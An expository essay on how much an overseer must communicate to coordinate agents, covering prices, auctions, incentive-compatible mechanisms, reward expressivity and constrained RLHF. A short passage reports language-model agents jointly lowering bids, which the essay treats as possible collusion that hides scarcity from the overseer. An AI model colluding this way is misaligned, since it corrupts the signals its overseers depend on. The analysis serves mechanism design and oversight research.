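12p + (a₁ − p)²/2 + (a₂ − p)²/2 + (a₃ − p)²/2.

The function's slope is 12 minus the number of hours requested, so the function is lowest at the price where requests equal supply. The overseer can't calculate the function, because it doesn't know the aᵢ, but it can calculate the slope from total demand. If the agents request too many hours, it can rule out every lower price. With 16 candidate prices, four rounds of requests are enough to find the right one. When there are several goods, each round rules out all the price combinations on one side of a plane, and finding n prices takes roughly n times as many rounds as finding one. Older methods that change prices by one unit at a time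 become slower as the values grow, because they need more steps to reach the right prices.

The overseer can't work out from total demand alone which agent should get which item. For substitutes, Paes Leme and Wong proved that prices alone can determine this exactly when there is only one best allocation. If two agents each value a single machine at 2, for example, no price can make one of them want it and the other not.

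In the example with two machines, no per-machine prices support the best allocation, but prices of 1.5 each nearly do. Agent 1 is content to take both machines, and agent 2 misses a gain of only 0.5. Adding up the inequalities as before proves that no other allocation can beat this one by more than 0.5. *Minimal Regret Walras Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets* (2025) gives algorithms for finding per-item prices with little regret of this kind. An overseer that can tolerate the loss can send two prices instead of the longer personal lists.

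### What limiting the rounds costs

Successive announcements take time, so an overseer may want to decide after one or two exchanges. Dobzinski and colleagues measured how much is lost by deciding this early in a simple problem, where each of n agents wants one item from a private list of acceptable items and the overseer wants to serve as many agents as possible.

Suppose a million agents each have a list of 1,001 items they want. The same thousand items are on every list, and each agent also wants one item that nobody else does, but it can't tell which one that is. If every agent names an item from its list at random, only about a thousand name the item that only they want. The rest compete for the thousand popular items, so the overseer can serve only about 2,000 agents. In a second round, the remaining agents see that the popular items are gone. Each names the one item left on its list,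 and all of them are served. Each message in both rounds takes only 20 bits.

Other cases take more rounds to resolve. In general, with n agents, a k-round procedure can serve the best possible number of agents divided by about n^(1/(k+1)). For a million agents, the divisor is about 1,000 after one round, 100 after two and 10 after five, ignoring constant factors. To get within a few percent of the best number, Dobzinski and colleagues use prices. In each round, every agent without an item names one of its most profitable items at random. Each named item goes to one of the agents that named it, even if another agent already held it, and the item's price rises slightly. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with n.

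In *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015) gave the first proof that several rounds of short messages can also be too few. They hid a smaller version of the problem inside a larger one, with popular items as decoys, and repeated this to make one layer per round. Each round then does little more than uncover the next layer, so the number of rounds for n agents must grow at least as fast as log log n, which is only about 4 for a million agents.

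Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah (2026), in *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries*, found how the number of rounds grows when an overseer gives an agent an ordering of the items and asks for the first acceptable one. With n agents and about n such questions per round, an overseer who can choose the orderings at random needs on the order of log n / log log n rounds to serve a fixed fraction of the maximum possible number of agents. Without randomness, the overseer needs about √n rounds. For a million agents, these formulas give roughly 5 and 1,000 rounds, again leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. Random orderings help because any fixed rule has some bad case in which too many agents name the same few items.

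Agents that want bundles also need a few rounds. Assadi (2017) showed this in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* for agents who never value two bundles together at more than the sum of their separate values. With modest communication, they need on the order of log m / log log m rounds to get a constant share of the best possible total value from m items, or even a share that shrinks only slowly as m grows. Dobzinski and colleagues had shown that log m rounds are enough for a slowly shrinking share. If all the agents report once, simultaneously, they can't guarantee a share much above 1/m^(1/4), which is a tenth for 10,000 items.

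### Tasks that depend on one another

An agent that needs one exact bundle, like agent 1 with its two machines, can describe what it needs in one line. But Qiu and colleagues proved that adding such agents makes the other agents harder to coordinate. In the second row of the table above, the share that modest communication can guarantee falls from half to a third.

One of their constructions shows how this happens. In terms of a computing centre, suppose each agent in one group uses its own machine and has many acceptable combinations of hours. On their own, these agents are easy to satisfy, because each can have its machine all day. But a second group of agents is then added, each of which needs every machine during one particular hour. To satisfy nearly everyone, the overseer has to find a small set of hours that suits everyone in the first group at once, and leave the other hours free.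 Each agent in the first group has exponentially many acceptable combinations, and the overseer can't reliably find one they share using only modest communication.

The list of prices can be longer when the value of one agent's work depends on what other agents do. Nisan and Segal's theorem still holds, but each price then applies to a complete plan for all the agents. If ten agents can each do their part in three ways, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint plans, and an agent may need a separate price for each.

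For AI agents, this suggests that an overseer should give tasks that depend heavily on one another to the same agent, or offer the resources for those tasks as one package. The agent can then handle the dependencies without anyone sending messages about them. This is an inference from theorems about honest agents, and it requires that their valuations already reflect what the overseer wants. It also helps only if the overseer knows which tasks belong together.

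Packages can be wasteful too. If another agent valued machines as agent 2 does, giving each of them one machine would yield 4, while selling the pair as a package would yield only 3. An overseer who doesn't know which packages to offer can let agents request the ones they need, and the requests are short if each agent wants only a few. Choosing the best compatible set of requests is a hard computing problem, but Nisan and Segal reported in 2006 that programs could already solve it exactly for hundreds of items.

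## How much more must be said when agents have aims of their own?

An agent that wants more machines than the overseer would give it can exaggerate what it needs. The results so far assume that agents answer honestly. More communication may be needed when each agent says whatever serves it best.

In the computing example, suppose each agent tries to maximise its gain minus what it pays, and the overseer sets the price at which requests add up to 12 hours. If all three agents ask honestly, agent 1 gains 42 from its 6 hours, pays 24 and keeps 18. If agent 1 instead asked as if its number were 7.75 rather than 10, the price would fall from 4 to 3.25, and it would get 4.5 hours and keep 20.25. The total gain would drop from 76 to about 74.3.

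In an equilibrium, no agent can do better for itself by changing only its own behaviour. Honest requests are not an equilibrium here, because agent 1 gains by departing from them. Researchers use several versions of the idea.

| Equilibrium | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Nash, as used here | The agents know one another's preferences, and none gains by changing only its own messages |
| Bayesian | Following the rules is best on average, given what an agent believes about the others' private facts |
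| Ex post | Following the rules is best whatever the others' private facts are, as long as the others follow the rules too |
| Dominant strategies | Following the rules is best whatever the others do |

### When agents know one another's preferences

For an exchange economy with n agents and l goods, reaching the competitive outcome takes n(l − 1) numbers if the agents are honest. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that reaching it in Nash equilibrium takes roughly n(l − 1) + l/(n − 1).

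| Agents | Goods | Honest agents | Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 147 | 172 |
| 11 | 50 | 539 | 544 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 49,000 | About 49,000 |

The extra numbers stop agents from influencing the prices they pay. If agent 1's own message set its price, agent 1 would announce a low one, so the other agents' messages have to set it. With many agents, the extra numbers add almost nothing to the total communication.

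Segal found that self-interest also adds little communication for the wide class of goals that an overseer can verify with a proposed outcome and a list of permitted options for each agent. The procedure needs at least three agents, and any outcome that all but one of them like best must count as acceptable. Two agents each announce the outcome and everybody's lists, and every agent names an outcome. If they all agree, that outcome goes ahead. A lone dissenter gets the outcome it proposes only if another agent's message put that outcome on the dissenter's list, so each agent chooses from a list it did not write. The procedure takes at most twice as many bits as verification, plus a few for each agent to name an outcome and help settle wider disagreements.

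If agents can respond to one another in stages, they may need far fewer bits. Suppose three agents are choosing among 1,000 work plans, and the procedure must be able to reach every plan that no other plan beats for all three. A one-stage procedure takes at least about 1,600 bits because the lists have to cover all the plans. Segal's takes about 3,200. The staged procedure never takes more than 74 bits. Three agents name a plan, and any agent can challenge it by naming another. Other agents then say whose lists contain the challenger's plan, but they never have to say where the remaining plans belong.

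The saving depends on what we count. For one-stage procedures, Segal, like Reiter and Reichelstein, counts every message agents could send, including those that never occur in equilibrium. For staged procedures, Segal counts only what agents say in the longest possible run. An agent's complete plan for answering every possible challenge would still be as long as the lists, but the agent never has to state it. If we counted only messages that occur in equilibrium, the one-stage procedure would often require exactly as much communication as verification.

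Both results assume that the agents know one another's preferences. Copies of the same AI model might predict one another well, but they would also need to know one another's local facts, and agents with dispersed knowledge usually don't.

### When preferences are private

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, study how to give an object to whichever of two agents values it more. If the agents are honest, agent 1 can state its value and agent 2 can say whether its own is higher. But agent 1 has a reason to be honest only if it pays roughly what the object is worth to agent 2. If agent 1 says 3 and agent 2's value is 1, the price should be about 1, but agent 2 never revealed that number. Fadel and Segal proved that no payments can make this method an ex post equilibrium, so the agents have to send more bits.

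The extra communication also has an upper limit. The agents can replace any conversation of b bits by stating in advance how they would answer at every point it could reach. That takes at most 2ᵇ − 1 bits, or 1,023 bits for a 10-bit conversation, and reveals enough to calculate the payments.

If the goal is efficiency, the overseer needs far less communication. After the split, each agent reports its gain, and the overseer pays each agent the sum of the others' gains instead of charging a price. In the computing example, agent 1 receives 24 + 10 = 34 on top of its own 42, for a total of 76. This equals the total gain of all the agents, so agent 1, like the overseer, wants that gain to be as large as possible. The method adds only three numbers to the messages, but the overseer pays out 152 to produce a gain of 76. If the payments are only points in a score, an overseer of AI agents can hand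 out as many as it likes. This is an inference, and it holds only if the agents try to maximise their scores and can't exchange points for anything scarce.

An overseer who has to balance its budget can instead charge each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Without agent 1, the other two would gain 49 from the 12 hours rather than 34, so agent 1 pays 15. Economists call these VCG payments, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. They make honesty a dominant strategy when agents report all their preferences at once, and an ex post equilibrium when they communicate in steps.

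To calculate each agent's payment, the overseer needs to know how much the other agents would gain if that agent were absent. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that verifying the payments as well as the best allocation takes no extra numbers when there is a single item, or when each agent wants only one of several different items. When the items are identical and each additional one is worth less to an agent, one price is enough to verify the best allocation. But if there are more agents than items, verifying the payments as well takes one number per item. For 100 identical machines and 101 agents, the count rises from 1 to 100.

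Payments can add far more communication when the overseer wants something other than efficiency. *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2008) gives examples in which supporting an ex post equilibrium multiplies the communication by roughly the number of agents. *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (Dobzinski and Ron, 2020) points out that this result holds only if agents with nothing to gain also pay nothing, and proves, without assuming this, that the increase can be exponential. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) independently proves that the increase can be exponential for ex post equilibrium with only two agents.

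In the example by Rubinstein and colleagues, one agent knows a long list of yes-or-no facts and doesn't care about the outcome. The other agent's situation depends on one of those facts, which helps decide between two neighbouring outcomes. With a million facts, honest agents need to exchange only about 40 bits, because the second agent can say which fact matters and how it values the two outcomes, and the first can reply with the right outcome.

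The second agent stays honest only if the payments for outcomes i and i + 1 differ by almost exactly 2ⁱ when fact i is true, and by almost nothing when it is false. These differences add up to the gap between the payments for the first and last outcomes, which is therefore a binary number whose digits show which of the million facts are true. At least one of those two payments must then take about half a million bits to write down.

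Rubinstein and colleagues found a second exponential gap, between ex post equilibrium and dominant strategies. In an ex post equilibrium, an agent can rely on the others to follow the rules. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, it must remain the agent's best choice even if another agent behaves bizarrely, for instance by changing what it says about the first agent's payment because of something the first agent said earlier.

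These are worst cases, and Dobzinski and Ron also found conditions that keep the extra communication moderate. When the payments are essentially unique, the extra communication is modest if there are few possible outcomes. It is also modest if payments only have to be right on average and a single private number describes each agent's preferences. The correct payment then depends on the area under a curve, which the overseer can estimate from the curve's height at one random point. Any single estimate may be far off, but the average is correct. This works only if agents care about their average payment and not about risk. Reinforcement learning usually trains systems to maximise average reward, so such payments may suit AI agents better than people, though this too is an inference.

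Achieving efficiency in Bayesian equilibrium takes no extra bits, because payments can be based on the conversation that honest agents would have anyway. But Fadel and Segal describe a problem with revealing the goal. A manager has a private goal, and an expert has private knowledge and its own preferences. The shortest method is for the manager to state the goal and the expert to say how to achieve it, but an expert who knows the goal can slant the answer. If the manager keeps the goal secret, the expert will answer honestly but must describe nearly everything it knows.

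Suppose there are 1,024 possible goals, and the expert knows one relevant yes-or-no fact for each. Stating the goal and getting the answer takes 11 bits, while getting it without revealing the goal takes about 1,024. An overseer who hides its goal from an AI agent to prevent manipulation may face the same trade-off if the agent has conflicting preferences and would act on them.

### How language-model agents respond

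The theorems assume that agents know what each option is worth to them and respond to signals accordingly. Experiments suggest that language-model agents do this fairly well when they rank a fixed list of options under clear rules, but much less well when they must judge their own abilities or react to only a total.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, asked agents running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to form five pairs, each matching, for example, a job seeker with a company. In one procedure, deferred acceptance, each job seeker submits a ranking of the companies and applies to its first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it prefers and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices until the rejections stop. No job seeker can do better by ranking dishonestly, whatever the others do. A ranking of five companies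 takes 7 bits, while agents that negotiated freely could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds.

The researchers ran 100 trials in each of 30 settings. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. Free negotiation between randomly paired agents produced one in no more than 60 percent of trials in any setting. When job seekers could choose whom to talk to, negotiation's success rate was usually below 70 percent but sometimes close to 100.

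The models also ranked options honestly much more often than human subjects, of whom only 45 to 55 percent did so in a comparable experiment. But the models' honesty didn't closely follow the theoretical incentives. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in a procedure called top trading cycles, yet the models were not always more honest there than in a variant of deferred acceptance without this guarantee. In some settings, fewer than half of the matchings from top trading cycles were efficient, although all of them would have been if the models had ranked honestly.

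The Kelly mechanism relies on a shorter signal. Agents bid for a resource and get shares in proportion to their bids. The price per unit is the sum of the bids divided by the capacity. If agents treat the price as fixed, the allocation is efficient. If they account for their own effect on it, efficiency can fall to three quarters of the best possible. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites this figure as a theoretical limit and does not measure it.

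In tests with Gemini Pro agents running in separate sessions, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium when agents were instructed to maximise their profit in the current round only. For two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2, this meant bidding 0.5 each and making a profit of 0.5. With another prompt, which included an explanation that both agents would profit if they lowered their bids together, they did so. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes a profit of 0.9.

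Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, but an overseer might see it as collusion. The price falls from 1 to 0.2 although the resource is just as scarce, so the price would mislead an overseer who uses it to decide whether to add capacity.

Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see every bid. When they saw only the sum of the bids, they behaved somewhat erratically and didn't approach the cooperative outcome, even though an agent needs only the sum to work out its best bid, just as it needed only the price in the computing example. An overseer can avoid some of this erratic behavior by telling agents exactly how to respond, since Yao and colleagues report that most models can follow an explicit instruction to choose the best response.

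Language-model agents may also not know what to bid. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models from 2025 to predict whether they would solve each of 93 software tasks and how many tokens of text they would need to process.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
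| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |

Fradkin and Krishnan turned these predictions into bids in a simulated auction. A model won a task if it bid less than a random price between 0 and 1 dollar, and lost 2 dollars if it then failed. Based on the risk of failure alone, the break-even bid is about 1.16 dollars at GPT-5.2's average prediction, which is above the highest possible price, but 0.48 dollars at its actual success rate. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4 percent of the auctions and earned 0.6 cents per task. It would have earned 38.5 cents per task if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve.

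No agent lied in this auction, because the researchers calculated the bids from the models' own predictions. Payments that reward honesty would not have fixed the problem. Telling each model about its past results raised the six models' average predicted success rate from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual 79.0 percent, but average profits hardly changed. The models still couldn't tell well enough which particular tasks they would solve.

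The six models also bid for 50 real assignments, and when one model failed, another made a second attempt. In a direct comparison, the market solved 23 tasks, and a central model that assigned the work solved 27. But an earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so a difference this small is weak evidence about which method is better.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, trained a small neural network to bid for each agent instead of relying on models' judgements of themselves. An agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent, and the agent that finishes it collects the reward. On questions that required searching several collections of documents, this market succeeded 73.4 percent of the time. A single controller succeeded 48.4 percent of the time with the same language model, and 78.8 percent with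 a larger model at about ten times the market's cost. With a different method of training the bidders, the market's success rate was only 40 percent.

Prices also failed when there was no competition. In a simulated translation task with only one agent for each step, the sole buyer learned to bid almost nothing, so agents earlier in the chain could not cover their costs and the market collapsed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored it. Even the successful document market did not rely on prices alone. A central language model scored how relevant each agent was to the current state of the task, and the agents based their bids on those scores.

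## What can a reward convey that a constraint cannot, and the reverse?

Instead of using bids and auctions, an overseer can set a price or reward for what the agents do, or give them a limit. If the overseer knows everything relevant, both signals can produce the same outcome. In the computing example, it can either charge 4 per hour or allow the three agents 6, 4 and 2 hours.

The price also measures the value of loosening the limit. With 12.1 hours to share instead of 12, the best total gain rises from 76 to about 76.4, a rate of 4 per extra hour. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit.

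Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the same equivalence holds for an agent that bears the cost of what it produces. At the best amount, one more unit would add as much to the cost as to the benefit. The overseer can order that amount, or offer a price per unit equal to the benefit of one more unit at that amount and let the agent choose how much to produce. The agent produces the same amount either way, as long as each unit costs it more than the one before.

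Weitzman doubted that prices save communication. An overseer with many producers can name one price instead of a quantity for each, but Weitzman called this advantage "a pretty thin reed" on which to rest the case for prices. Choosing the right price takes the same information as choosing the right quantities.

### When the overseer doesn't know the costs

Suppose an agent tests software before its release. The overseer knows what the tests are worth, but only the agent will find out what they cost. Ideally, the overseer would send a schedule with the right number of tests for every possible cost. Weitzman assumes that such a schedule is too complicated to send, so the overseer has to fix a single number in advance, either a price or a quantity. The expected advantage of the price is

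Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. It measures how unsure the overseer is.
- C″ is how much the marginal cost rises with each unit.
- B″ is how much the marginal benefit changes with each unit. It is negative when further units are worth less and less.

The price is better when Δ is positive, and the quantity is better when Δ is negative. The formula is exact for quadratic curves and approximate for others, and it assumes that uncertainty about costs is unrelated to uncertainty about benefits.

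Suppose the marginal cost of testing is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected (σ² = 4) and rises by 2 with each additional thousand tests (C″ = 2). An agent that earns a fixed price per test then runs a thousand fewer tests when costs are high and a thousand more when they are low.

| | B″ = −1 | B″ = −4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best change in tests if the marginal cost is 2 higher | −0.67 | −0.33 |
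| Actual change at a fixed price | −1 | −1 |
| Actual change at a fixed quantity | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost that the price saves | 1 | 1 |
| Expected benefit that the price loses | 0.5 | 2 |
| Advantage of the price, Δ | 0.5 | −1 |

At a fixed price, the agent reacts too strongly because it ignores that each test becomes more valuable when there are fewer of them. At a fixed quantity, it doesn't react at all. Reacting too strongly is the smaller mistake when B″ is −1, where the price is better by 0.5, but the larger one when B″ is −4, where the quantity is better by 1.

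An overseer should fix a price when the marginal benefit of the agent's output changes more slowly than its marginal cost, and a quantity when the marginal benefit changes faster. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends this rule to several governments whose pollution affects one another, provided their uncertainties are independent.

Weitzman's examples of when to set quantities rather than prices include a rescue operation that needs a definite number of aircraft, where too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless. Quantities also work better when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price then makes the agent produce far too much or far too little. AI agents that rent computing at a constant rate may be close to this case, though this is an inference.

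In Weitzman's model only the overseer knows the benefits, so the price conveys information about the goal, unlike the price of computing time. The agent learns from the price what one more unit is worth and uses its local knowledge to decide how much to produce. If the overseer orders a quantity instead, the agent knows how much to produce but not how much it would matter to produce less. Using a price this way with AI agents requires them to count costs as the overseer would.

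Prices become more attractive with more agents, because the agents' separate reactions partly cancel out. If n similar agents share the testing and their costs vary independently, the advantage of the price in the second column becomes 1 − 2/n. With two agents, the price and the quantity are equally good, and with ten, the price is better by 0.8. If all the agents' costs rise and fall together, the quantity is still better by 1. Copies of one AI model running on the same hardware may well resemble this case. The overseer can also combine the two signals by fixing the total and using a price to divide it, as in the computing example.

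Weitzman considered only messages that give each agent a single number. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, lets the overseer announce any schedule of payments based on the agent's output, and finds that a single quantity can still be best. Kang's overseer knows how likely each level of cost is but only the average benefit of another unit, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In the testing example, the benefit might be concentrated in the situations where tests cost the most, which is where an agent paid a price per test runs the fewest. The extra tests it runs where they cost little would then achieve nothing. To guard against this case, the overseer should require the same number of tests whatever they cost.

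Weitzman's formula gives the opposite answer. The marginal benefit is constant in Kang's model, so B″ is 0, and with σ² = 4 and C″ = 2 the price comes out ahead by 1. The results differ because Weitzman's overseer knows that costs and benefits are unrelated and maximises the average result, while Kang's doesn't know how they are related and plans for the worst case. If Kang's overseer knows that tests tend to be most valuable when their cost is low, a price equal to the average benefit is best again.

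### Tasks that no reward for single steps can express

In reinforcement learning, the overseer usually directs an agent with a reward for each step, based only on the agent's current situation and action. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, typically counting later ones for less. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do.

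A smaller example of theirs, retold here with buttons, shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The overseer wants it to press different colours in the two rooms, but doesn't care which colour it presses where. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in room 1, and r₂ and b₂ those in room 2. The two acceptable behaviours should tie for the highest total, v, and the other two should fall short by at least some margin ε:

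r₁ + b₂ = v and b₁ + r₂ = v

r₁ + r₂ ≤ v − ε and b₁ + b₂ ≤ v − ε

Adding the equalities shows that the four rewards sum to 2v, but adding the inequalities shows that they sum to at most 2v − 2ε. The margin ε therefore can't be greater than 0, so no reward expresses the task.

Abel and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. For each behaviour, a program calculates how often the agent would take each action in each situation. The behaviour's total reward is then the sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these frequencies. The program searches for rewards that give all acceptable behaviours the same total, and that put this total above the total for every behaviour differing from an acceptable one in a single action, by the largest possible margin. A suitable reward exists only if that margin is above 0. Standard linear programming methods can do this search efficiently. The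 researchers tried the test on random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward.

The overseer could reward red in room 1 and blue in room 2, which makes one acceptable behaviour the best. The agent then can't use its local knowledge to choose between the acceptable behaviours, for example if the red button in room 1 sticks.

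The test also requires a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. An overseer with a clear goal may therefore still need to know the particular environment to write a reward for it.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Agents in complex environments rarely find the best behaviour, so a reward should also rank imperfect behaviours correctly. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that when an overseer has several objectives, a single reward can rank behaviours correctly only if the overseer's ranking follows a weighted sum of those objectives.

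A weighted sum can express that an hour saved is always worth 20 dollars. Outside trivial cases, it can't express strict priorities, the goal of improving whichever objective is doing worst, or a constraint, such as keeping accidents below a certain rate and, within that limit, delivering as many parcels as possible.

A constraint alone is also incomplete. Many behaviours may satisfy it, and the agent still needs to know which of them the overseer prefers and how much effort a better one is worth. The lists of permitted options described earlier worked as minimal messages because the agents had their own preferences.

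Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. An overseer may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually describe such caution with a curve that flattens as the total rises, so that each further gain matters less. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the usual weighting of later rewards, no other reward function can reproduce such a curve for every possible course of events. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a reward that depends only on the current step can't reflect that.

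Some instructions concern what must remain possible, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must never lose the option. In any one environment, the overseer could penalise every situation that rules out a return, but identifying those situations requires detailed knowledge of the environment. The overseer can use the same short sentence in every environment, but no single reward expresses the instruction in all of them.

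### The patrol

Suppose a robot guards two gates and must spend at least 40 percent of its time at each. The overseer gives it one fixed reward for each hour at gate A and another for each hour at gate B, and moving between them takes no time. If the reward is higher at gate A, the robot does best by always staying there, and likewise for gate B. If the rewards are equal, every split of its time gives the same total, including staying at one gate. So no fixed pair of rewards ensures that a robot maximising its total reward will meet the 40 percent requirement.

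Adding a third place to the patrol doesn't help either. Suppose the robot should spend 40 percent of its time at each gate and 20 percent at a depot, where it does useful work worth 1 per hour. If the reward at both gates is less than 1 per hour, the robot never leaves the depot. If the reward at one gate is more than 1 and more than at the other gate, it never leaves that gate. The right patrol can earn the maximum reward only if the reward is the same at all three places, and then every other way of dividing its time among them earns just as much. This example adapts one from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much as possible in a third.

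The limits have a shadow price. Each hour at a gate takes away an hour of work at the depot, so the price is 1. But a robot rewarded at this price has no reason to prefer one place to another, because an hour at a gate always earns the same reward, whereas an hour of computing was worth less the more an agent already had. The overseer therefore can't direct the robot with the price, even knowing it exactly, but two numbers, 40 percent and 40 percent, describe the requirement completely.

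### What memory restores

The overseer could let the reward depend on more than the current step. In the button example, one bit of memory is enough. If the agent remembers which colour it pressed last, the overseer can reward it for pressing the other one.

For the patrol, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method keeps one running number λ for each limit and updates it after every period:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − s)).

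Here c is the required share of time, s is the share the robot actually spent there in the last period, and η sets the size of the correction. With one-hour periods and η = 1, a gate's number rises by 0.4 when the robot is elsewhere and falls by 0.6 when it is there. The robot treats this number as the gate's current reward. It goes to the gate with the higher number if that number is above 1, choosing gate A in a tie, and otherwise works at the depot. If both numbers start at 0, it settles into this pattern after five hours:

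| Hour | Number for gate A | Number for gate B | Where the robot goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Depot |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Gate A |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Gate B |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Gate A |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Gate B |

Both numbers then return to 1.0 and the pattern repeats, with the robot spending exactly 40 percent of its time at each gate. An overseer looking for the right price of computing time corrects it in the same way, but that price can settle at 4. The patrol numbers must keep changing because no fixed pair directs the robot correctly.

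Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent using this method meets its limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible result. They also simulated an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

This method needs little communication if the robot can observe its own compliance. The overseer sends the two shares and the update rule once, and the robot keeps the running numbers itself. If only the overseer can measure compliance, as when a limit applies to the combined energy use of many agents, the overseer has to send a new number for each limit in every period.

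Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found that remembering one number per objective is enough when the objectives discount the future at different rates. Remembering everything would be far more demanding, because an agent that makes one of two choices on each of 30 days can have more than a billion different histories.

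In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but lowers the value of work by only 10 percent. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. Pitis solves this by keeping a running weight for each objective and multiplying it every day by that objective's discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so the agent now prefers to start working.

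A limit on total spending or harm can also become part of a reward if the agent remembers how much of its allowance is left. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds its allowance. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violations of the constraint. However, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty, but not an infinite one.

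Memory alone isn't enough for an agent to follow the instruction to keep a way back open. The agent also has to know or learn which moves its environment allows.

### Limits in the training of language models

Developers can use both signals to train a language model. In Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, one model learns from human judgements to score how helpful an answer is, and another learns to score how harmful it is. Developers then train the language model to be as helpful as possible on average, without drifting too far from its original behaviour, while keeping average harm at or below a threshold.

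During training, the limit on harm becomes a penalty in the reward. In an experiment with the small language model Pythia-70m, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies each answer's harm score by a number ξ, subtracts the result from its helpfulness score, and trains the model on the difference. The model receives only this combined score, not the limit itself.

As with the patrol, a penalty weight that produces the right average may not produce any individual model that behaves correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual method guarantees only that the limit is met on average, and that averaging a large model's parameters doesn't solve this. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit.

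Even this limit applies to the average harm score, not to each answer. If harm scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.01, a model could give a maximally harmful answer once in every hundred, as long as the other 99 are harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses an average despite this because a limit on every answer would make training depend on the worst possible answer, which, according to the paper, would probably make training brittle.

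A developer also can't measure average harm exactly, because it sees only a sample of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model under a stricter limit than the real one. They then test whether its average harm stays within the real limit after allowing for sampling error. They applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

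The threshold in these methods is a single number, but it is meaningless without the model that scores harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such constraints are too complex and context-dependent to specify easily by hand, and learns them from data instead. The overseer therefore has to supply all the examples that show what counts as harm before sending the threshold.

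## How much does one reward tell a learning agent?

A language model in training gets a score for each answer it produces, and it has to learn from many such scores what the overseer wants. Unlike the price of computing time, these scores carry goal information, but each one carries very little. The simplest score is pass or fail, and it carries one bit if both results are equally likely. If the agent nearly always fails, one more failure is hardly news. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, a score carries on average

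H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If an agent succeeds 1 percent of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits of information and a failure carries about 0.015 bits. Because successes are rare, the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt.

Suppose the overseer has one of 100 work plans in mind. Naming it takes 6.6 bits. If the agent proposes one plan at a time and hears only "right" or "wrong", it needs about 50 proposals on average. If it could propose half of the remaining plans at once and hear whether the right one was among them, each answer would carry about one bit, and seven answers would be enough. How much a reward tells the agent therefore depends on what the agent tries as well as on what the overseer sends.

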